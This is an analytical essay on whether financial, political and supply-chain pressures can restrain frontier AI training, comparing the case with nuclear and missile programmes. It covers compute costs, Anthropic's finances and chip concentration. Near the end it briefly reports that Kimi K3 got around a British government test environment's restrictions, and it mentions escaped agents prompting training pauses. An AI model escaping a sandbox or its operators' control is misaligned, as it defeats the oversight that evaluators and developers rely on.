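Two powerful countries can still restrain each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 although nobody could force them to, and each could resume building if the other cheated. A cap on training could last in the same way if both governments preferred joint restraint to a race and each could detect cheating in time to respond. Neither government currently says it prefers joint restraint. Cheating would also be harder to detect than in 1972, because missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build and that satellites could photograph, whereas a training run takes weeks or months inside a data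 centre and looks much the same from outside as other heavy use of the chips.

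## What training costs, who pays and who owns the chips

Both treaty proposals would limit the number of operations in a training run, so they depend on strong models needing a great deal of computing power. Such models need less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, and IT之家 reports that many of the models took far fewer operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of the 2026 Claude models took less than five times as many operations as GPT-4.

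This already matters because California's frontier safety law uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on that number had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June, Anthropic has recommended the European Union's threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

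### The final run and the research around it

Kaplan gave a figure in operations, but chip prices allow a rough estimate in dollars. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that during training, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or nearly four months on 25,000 chips. The H200, which calculates about as fast, sells for around $27,000. Over five years of constant use, that comes to 62 cents an hour, or $43 million for the run. Doubling this to allow for buildings, networking and electricity gives roughly $90 million. A company that rents its chips would also have to cover the owner's profit.

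Some runs are much larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. At the same rate, that run would cost $1.3 billion, though newer chips should lower the cost.

Developers spend far more on computing than these final runs require. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). That includes the cost of serving customers, who paid Anthropic nearly $4.6 billion that year. Unless Anthropic served them at a loss, at least $2.7 billion went on other things, mainly research, training and free use. That $2.7 billion would have paid for about 30 runs at $90 million each.

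Much of the research consists of testing methods that may never reach a finished model. AI agents, which also need chips, now do a growing part of it. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. These research costs help explain why developing a leading model costs billions when a final run can cost $90 million.

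Companies have committed to spending much more in future. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A draft of its share prospectus put its infrastructure spending over the next decade at no less than $518 billion, which averages about $52 billion a year, seven times the 2025 bill. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts about $800 billion of commitments in the version published a month later. Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) reports that Meta expects capital investments of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 alone, although that covers its whole business.

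### Investors, lenders and neighbours

Private investors have carried most of the risk so far. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, compared with revenue of about $21 billion since the start of 2023. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers are covering more of the cost as the company grows. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents and made its first operating profit.

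*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a half-year loss of $80.7 billion in its headline, but this figure is a poor measure of training costs. About $72.4 billion of the loss arose because Anthropic had become more valuable. Investors holding notes convertible into shares gained from the rise, and accounting rules record their gain as the company's loss.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and Anthropic rents computing power from both. Lenders also finance chips for Anthropic through companies set up to borrow money, buy the chips and rent them to it. The chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these deals raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus.

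No legislature votes on the budget for the next Claude, which is a large difference from the weapons programmes. Senators could vote every year on money for the Safeguard missile defence system, and Congress eventually refused to keep it running. Elected officials can influence an AI company's training budget only indirectly, through permits, tax breaks and electricity charges. The households that help to pay for new power lines have no say in the investment, and the people who could refuse to fund it hope to profit from the next model.

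### Debt before and after the contract

Worried lenders could restrain training by making new data centres harder to finance. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's financing is circular because Amazon and Google invest in the company and get some of the money back as payment for computing power. If Anthropic lost its customers, its investors, landlords and lenders could all lose money at the same time.

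Investors had become nervous before the Bank's warning. In October some of them cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs*. Share prices had fallen sharply around the world, borrowing costs had risen, and several companies had postponed share sales.

Unlike a voluntary pause, a credit squeeze would affect many developers at once, so no single company would have to slow down while its rivals remained well funded. But it would affect developers unequally. Google and Meta can draw on large businesses outside AI, whereas Anthropic depends on selling access to its models. A squeeze might therefore change which companies lead more than it slows frontier development.

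Once a company has signed its contracts, the money it owes pushes it to keep training. About 80% of the $518 billion, or more than $400 billion, is money that Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay however little computing power it uses. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," it told investors. Amodei said early in 2026 that a company that had bought enough computing power for tenfold annual growth would "go bankrupt" if growth were fivefold instead.

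Such a company needs to keep its customers, and many of Anthropic's largest have no long-term contract. It also has to keep improving what it sells. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a model's market price falls by about 25% in six weeks unless it can do something that cheaper models can't.

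Selling shares to the public adds to this pressure. Anthropic's sale in November 2026 was expected to raise as much as $100 billion, which would delay its need for new funds. But the company must now report its results regularly to shareholders who bought shares expecting growth, and its growth had already slowed from about 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which The Straits Times describes as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI.

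Anthropic told prospective shareholders about its pretraining delay and still sold them shares, so the pressure was not overwhelming. For most of 2026, though, finance sped training up more than it slowed it down. SpaceX raised $86 billion in June, and Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion in the week Anthropic published its prospectus. There is no public evidence that a lender's refusal has postponed a training run.

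### An idle site and a postponed run

The chips that train a model can also run models for customers, so a company that postpones a training run can keep earning money from them. But it earns nothing from a finished data centre that cannot get power or permission to operate.

Published figures give a rough cost for such an idle site. Belfield estimated in 2024 that building a five-gigawatt site for a frontier training run would take "hundreds of billions of dollars". If that means $200 billion to $300 billion, one gigawatt costs $40 billion to $60 billion. Anthropic leases Google's chips for five years at a time, and spreading the cost over that period gives $670 million to $1 billion a month. Accounting for the longer life of buildings and power equipment would lower this estimate, while including interest would raise it. Anthropic's entire compute bill averaged about $1.5 billion a month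 in the first half of 2026.

The 25,000 chips in the example of a training run are a much smaller expense. At $27,000 each, doubled as before and spread over five years, they would cost about $23 million a month if they sat idle, but somebody would probably use them. Between April and November 2026, weekly requests per active user from OpenAI's business customers to its frontier models increased 3.5-fold, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute. If the chips freed by a postponed run earned half as much per dollar, they would still cover their cost.

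Postponing a run therefore costs a developer little cash. The main risk is falling behind rivals and losing the income a better model would bring. This helps explain how Anthropic could afford to delay pretraining while owing so much for computing power. A developer will resist a freeze much more strongly if it leaves a finished site idle.

### Losing 30% of the compute

Developers can also make up for a shortage of chips with better methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that estimates of how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves range from threefold to 60-fold a year.

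Suppose that better methods make compute six times as useful each year, and that a developer loses 30% of the compute it had planned to use. The developer catches up when the remaining 70% becomes as useful as the original amount was at the start. This happens after *t* years, where 0.7 × 6^*t* = 1, so *t* is ln(1/0.7) divided by ln 6, or about 0.2 years (2.4 months).

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Delay from losing 30% of compute |
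|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 6.7 months |
| 3 times | 3.9 months |
| 6 times | 2.4 months |
| 60 times | 1 month |

The lowest rate, about 1.9 times a year, comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of them. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44 times. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and they left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods, so the rate at the frontier is probably higher.

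ChinaTalk similarly argues that in a US slowdown, a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall less far behind than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. The gap would be even smaller if the company kept adding chips.

But the 2.4-month estimate holds only if methods improve just as fast with fewer chips, and researchers need chips to find out which methods work. Suppose that losing 30% of the compute makes research 15% slower. A year's worth of improvements then takes just over 14 months, and the 2.4 months of catching up become 2.8. The developer reaches the point it would have reached after one year almost five months late, and it falls about two months further behind in each additional year of shortage. If research slows by the full 30%, the delay after the first year is eight and a half months.

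The real figure depends partly on what the company chooses to cut and on who does the research. The company could protect its researchers by limiting customers' use, though its income would fall. Human researchers can still think and write when chips are scarce, but AI agents cannot work without them. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, according to the company's own index. As that share grows, a loss of compute should slow research more. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms but still considers compute fundamental to research.

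This gives regulators a reason to look beyond the final training run. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve capabilities, including its experiments. They say it is difficult to decide what to count, because companies would relabel their work to escape the limit. They would rather count some harmless research by mistake than miss research that speeds up progress, and they leave out work that needs little compute. Anthropic has already measured something similar, and found that it used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026. A limit on the rest would restrain the company much more than a limit on a single run.

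### Few makers and few owners

Frontier training depends on very few suppliers, such as ASML for chipmaking machines and TSMC for chips. Belfield compares this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of goods that could help a country build a nuclear weapon. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have 1 to 3.

Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and developers often rent it from their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic while building or selling rival models. They also resell Claude to their own customers, which brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Elon Musk's AI company, also a competitor, has agreements that could supply Anthropic with up to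 $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029. Any of these suppliers could restrict Anthropic by withholding chips, but it would lose a very large customer.

#### Why concentration helps

A government that wanted to limit training could start with the chips. Belfield suggests letting companies assemble very large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Data centres could report how customers use their chips, and auditors could check by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. A small regulator could plausibly supervise a few dozen huge sites this way, but not a million small ones.

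Companies can also coordinate more easily when there are few of them, since each has fewer rivals that might refuse to slow down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper, cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that small groups can manage a shared resource if they monitor one another and punish cheating with escalating penalties. Ostrom's cases fit a handful of frontier developers better than the paper's own conclusion does. It argues that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons partly because the field is easy to enter, which is hard to reconcile with the high cost of frontier training.

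#### Why it can hurt

Large companies also have more money and more reason to resist restraint. Barnett expects them to lobby against it, because their leaders tend to be the people who believe most strongly in AI's benefits and will gain the most from it. An AI company apparently paid for an AI-written news site devoted to discrediting critics. But the industry's spending brought mixed results in the midterm elections, and one AI company, Anthropic, paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules.

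A government can also protect a company as a national champion because it sees the company's success as the country's own. American politicians who oppose a slowdown because of China already talk about the leading developers this way. But such protection has limits. The Trump administration took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 and is still fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk.

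AI companies' debts may protect them from limits on training better than patriotism does. Lenders and suppliers have planned on AI continuing to improve. A strict limit on training could leave data centres half empty and loans unpaid, so banks and pension savers might oppose it alongside the developers. Concentrated ownership of chips makes such a limit easier to enforce, but it may also make governments less willing to impose one.

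### How the leverage may fade

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 operations. *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, examines what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Some of these dangers, such as the companies' political influence, are reversible, but others are not. Barnett considers improvements in algorithms almost impossible to undo, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

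Any fixed limit on compute weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. Lowering the legal threshold tenfold, as Anthropic recommends, would therefore work for little more than a year before equally capable models fell below it again. If the same pace lasted five years, a single H100 could train today's 10^26 model in about a year. A model that is dangerous today would still be dangerous then, even though the frontier would have advanced.

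Secrecy slows the spread of efficient methods. When METR reviewed Anthropic's recent progress, the company removed details of what was driving it. McCandlish said publishing them might give others "a road map" for going faster, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how quickly a limit on compute is becoming less effective.

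Developers may also learn to train across many small sites that no government has registered. Smuggling makes this easier, because smuggled chips leave no sales records. Barnett suggests building chips that report their location, and encouraging small users to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Renting would keep the chips where inspectors could find them. It would also make the largest owners richer and more powerful, which would add to the lobbying that Barnett fears.

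Finishing a dangerous model would cause the most abrupt loss of leverage. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a company cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. From then on, governments would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, which means monitoring far more machines.

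Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is and argues that governments should therefore act early. That reasoning applies at any time, and would have supported early action just as well in 2023. But the measures Barnett recommends now are mostly modest and would not stop any training run. They include counting chips, testing ways to monitor them and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

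Control over chip manufacturing is likely to last longest. Efficient training methods spread through papers and code, but a rival chip industry needs factories, machines and suppliers, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Governments could still track new chips at the factory even after losing count of existing ones.

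## Whether the explanations from weapons programmes fit AI

Frontier AI has faced all the pressures that acted on weapons programmes, but they have had less effect on it. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan eventually abandoned their nuclear weapons work, but no leading AI company has given up frontier training.

| Weapons case and result | AI case | What the AI pressure touched | Result by December 2026 |
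|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists oppose the hydrogen bomb: three months' delay at most | Company leaders pause training | Training runs | Delays of 11 days to at least six weeks |
| Suburbs oppose Sentinel: new sites elsewhere | Residents oppose data centres | Sites | Dozens of projects stopped, but faster construction overall |
| Sweden's armed forces prefer other weapons: no bomb | Investors and lenders weigh the cost | Training budgets | Higher spending |
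| Washington presses South Korea and Taiwan: an end to both programmes | Washington restricts chips for China | Chips | Perhaps two to three months of China's lag, and some training moved abroad |
| Senators turn against Safeguard: one finished site | Voters say AI is moving too fast | Safety plans and reporting | No legal limit on training |

### Four parallels

Protesters forced the Army to move Sentinel's missile bases within months, and opponents of data centres have also had most of their success with individual sites. But moving did more damage to Sentinel than it does to AI training. A thick shield over American cities needed bases nearby, so the Army gave up the option of building one when it left the suburbs, whereas a data centre in Texas can train the same model as one in Virginia. Sentinel's successor, Safeguard, also needed money from Congress every year, unlike AI training.

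The scientists of 1949 could only advise Truman, whereas Altman and Amodei can stop their own companies' training. But Truman's decision settled the matter for the whole country, and each of them decides for only one company, so a pause at Anthropic leaves Google free to continue.

The physicist Leo Szilard is a closer precedent. Before the atomic bomb existed, he urged other physicists to keep their research on splitting atoms secret. Like the company leaders, he needed competitors to hold back together, and he had limited or ambiguous success at best, according to a study described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

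McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that AI experts also have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did. Company leaders in particular have a lot to lose if a rival overtakes them. For such situations, McNamara recommends a Cold War method in which one side takes a voluntary step and keeps inviting the others to match it. Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators worked roughly this way, since Altman soon matched it, but no rival is known to have matched Anthropic's pretraining delay.

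Sweden's air force lost interest in the bomb when it realised that the money would have to come from funds for its new combat aircraft. AI companies face a similar trade-off when they divide a limited supply of chips among customers, research and safety. But a better model attracts customers and investors who help pay for the next one, while a Swedish bomb would have earned nothing. Delay also made the bomb less attractive to Sweden, whereas an AI company that delays training a model can later use better methods to train it for less money.

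South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure because they depended on the United States for their security and much else. China depends on the United States for chips but not for protection. Its position is closer to that of Pakistan, which lost access to a French plant and turned to another technology, much as DeepSeek is turning to Huawei's chips.

The best precedent for an agreement with China may be the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. A RAND study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. China Daily, a state newspaper, made a similar complaint in September 2026, when it called the appeals for a slowdown from Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's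 *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Amodei's plan is open to the same objection because it would preserve the American lead.

### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the technologies differ greatly but argues that the comparison can still be useful. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history and learn from its failed plans. They also cite the ambitious proposals of the 1940s to show that governments once took such ideas seriously. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. Hatz left out works that make no recommendations about AI, so her review is a poor guide to how many scholars reject the analogy altogether.

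This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker reason to base predictions on it. The fact that a pressure slowed a bomb programme is a reason to expect it to slow AI only if the two technologies are alike in whatever made the pressure work. Critics have found four important differences.

#### AI is useful to civilians

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear technology provides less than 10% of the world's energy and that its most important geopolitical use is in weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, so a government that restricts it gives up much more. Military and civilian AI are also hard to tell apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this puts AI in an arms control "dead zone",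 where inspectors could check compliance only by gaining access to a country's military and economic secrets.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that governments have separated civilian from military uses before. The United States helped South Korea build power reactors while stopping it from acquiring a reprocessing plant. Barnett would similarly limit the training of new models by treaty but let people keep using existing ones. Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable through common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware.

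A single training run can produce both the skills that customers pay for and the dangerous ones, so a developer cannot give up only the dangerous part, as a country can give up a reprocessing plant and keep its nuclear power stations. Restraint is still possible, but it requires a larger sacrifice than it did for most countries that gave up the bomb.

#### Capability is a matter of degree

AI Frontiers argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. That leaves no obvious point at which to stop developing AI.

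The threshold for nuclear weapons was less clear than this suggests. Sweden spent years studying how to build a bomb without deciding to build one, and the hydrogen bomb was a far more powerful version of a weapon the United States already had. AI Frontiers also concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons. In the meantime, governments or companies would have to choose a limit themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not agree on how to measure capability.

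#### Software is easy to copy

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce. Chips are a poor equivalent, according to AI Frontiers, because of smuggling, Chinese chipmaking and better training methods. A finished model is even harder to contain. oiip's *The Great AI Game* reports that open models consistently catch up with the leading ones within months.

The usual reply to the objection that AI models are easy to copy is that somebody has to train a model before anyone can copy it, and frontier training still needs huge data centres. One author covered in Hatz's review thinks verifying an AI treaty could be about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips. Easy copying is therefore a strong objection to plans to stop today's models from spreading, but a weaker one to limits on training the next model.

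#### Leadership brings prestige

Governments that consider building nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty face strong international stigma, which McNamara counts among the barriers to the weapons' spread. Leading in AI, by contrast, brings admiration. Several of the works Hatz reviews also point out that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has created agreement about AI's dangers.

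Attitudes can change, since nuclear weapons once brought prestige too, as India's pride in its 1974 test shows. But the treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force, which is far too slow for AI. McNamara suggests starting with narrower military uses, such as autonomous weapons and targeted killings, but thinks even that is unlikely for now. A stigma against training more capable models seems even less likely to develop soon.

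### Does competition override everything else?

Some writers think competition is so strong that domestic pressures hardly matter. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one between a few companies and the other between two superpowers, with only financial and physical limits. Dasdan argues that each competitor does better by continuing regardless of what the others do, as in a true prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about governing such weapons.

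Both wrote before the summer of 2026. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that "voluntary pauses fail to materialize", but OpenAI and Anthropic between them paused some of their training four times in the following year. A country at war is also a poor model for a company with its own reasons to stop, such as escaped agents. Competition better explains why most of the pauses were short and why both companies kept releasing models.

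Competition between countries can also favour slowing down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses game theory to examine a pause agreement between the United States and China. In its model, both countries can gain by slowing together, because they reduce the risk of catastrophe and spend less on development. But the agreement holds only while each country would still have time to respond if the other secretly moved ahead. Patell and Guest argue that restraint could also make a frightened rival less likely to attack.

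The same rivalry could lead to either a race or an agreement to slow down, so it cannot by itself explain why Washington refused even to explore such an agreement.

### Is China racing?

Washington's refusal rested on the belief that China is racing to overtake the United States. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this, arguing that China has put long-term development ahead of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

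Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives some of the evidence. China's most comprehensive AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led project would require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

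Many of the Americans who describe a race have something to gain from it. In 2017 Altman told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI has used the same argument against restrictions on copyrighted material, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

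Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry with earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats and had inside information. They also point out that a government fully committed to a race would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Sagan's domestic politics model explains that decision better than his security model, since the sales helped an American company and a foreign rival. The later crackdown on rented chips fits the security model better.

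Transformer also has a possible conflict of interest, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. The article is nevertheless critical of Amodei's part in promoting the race.

Chinese developers may also be more ambitious than the official plans suggest. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival but did not call for a slowdown. The investment comparison is weak evidence of what Chinese companies want, because they have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips.

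Chinese AI companies have some of the same safety problems as their American rivals. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. These companies therefore have a practical reason to pause, whether or not they are racing to superintelligence.

Even if China isn't racing, American companies are racing one another. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this as the actual race to AGI. It would continue if China stopped tomorrow. But these companies are all subject to one government, which could limit them together. The main argument against doing so is fear of China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this fear has already weakened domestic regulation. If the fear is exaggerated,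 Washington could slow its companies at less risk than it claims.

That risk would not disappear, though, because Chinese developers are only months behind and could catch up during a long American pause even if they were not aiming for superintelligence.

Talk of a race may also help to start one. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. Sagan described how foreign pressure can strengthen a weapon's opponents at home, but in this case it weakened the people arguing for caution.

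### Choosing the cases fairly

People remember Sweden and Sentinel because a programme stopped or moved, and such cases can make restraint look more common than it is. Suppose 100 programmes came under pressure and governments gave up 20 of them. If historians wrote about 15 of those 20 but only ten of the other 80, restraint would have succeeded in 15 of the 25 published cases, or 60%, which is three times the real rate of 20%.

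The bias can also run the other way. Miller's count of sanctions against existing weapons programmes left out governments that never started one because they feared sanctions. A list of nuclear powers is similarly misleading because it leaves out countries that worked on nuclear weapons but turned back. In a Russian article on nuclear reversal, the political scientist Harald Müller argues that the picture looks quite different if one counts every country that has done such work since 1945. *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) also examines why states give it up.

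Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) offers a better starting point. It records whether each country was not considering nuclear weapons, considering them, pursuing them or already had them from 1938 to 2023. A researcher could check whether, among all countries that considered a bomb, those under a particular pressure turned back more often than the rest. Mattiacci and Jones, who call the existing evidence on reversals "largely piecemeal", use a statistical model that covers pursuit, acquisition and reversal together.

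Nuclear weapons alone would still be too narrow a sample for a commercial technology. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists other technologies held back by safety concerns, taboos or chance, including nuclear power, human cloning and inheritable gene editing. Some are weak examples. Restrictions on genetic tests sold directly to Americans lasted only from 2013 to 2017. The paper also lists biological weapons as held back since about the 1940s, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for decades after that. A fair sample would also need technologies that spread despite attempts to restrict them, such as drones in Ukraine.

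For AI, the sample should start with planned training runs instead of announced pauses. It should include runs that went ahead over staff objections and runs that started late because of missing chips or software faults. OpenAI's and Anthropic's four pauses should not count as four independent cases, because similar break-ins prompted most of them. Outsiders can't yet assemble such a sample. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could, if the companies let them record each run's planned start date and the reason for any change.
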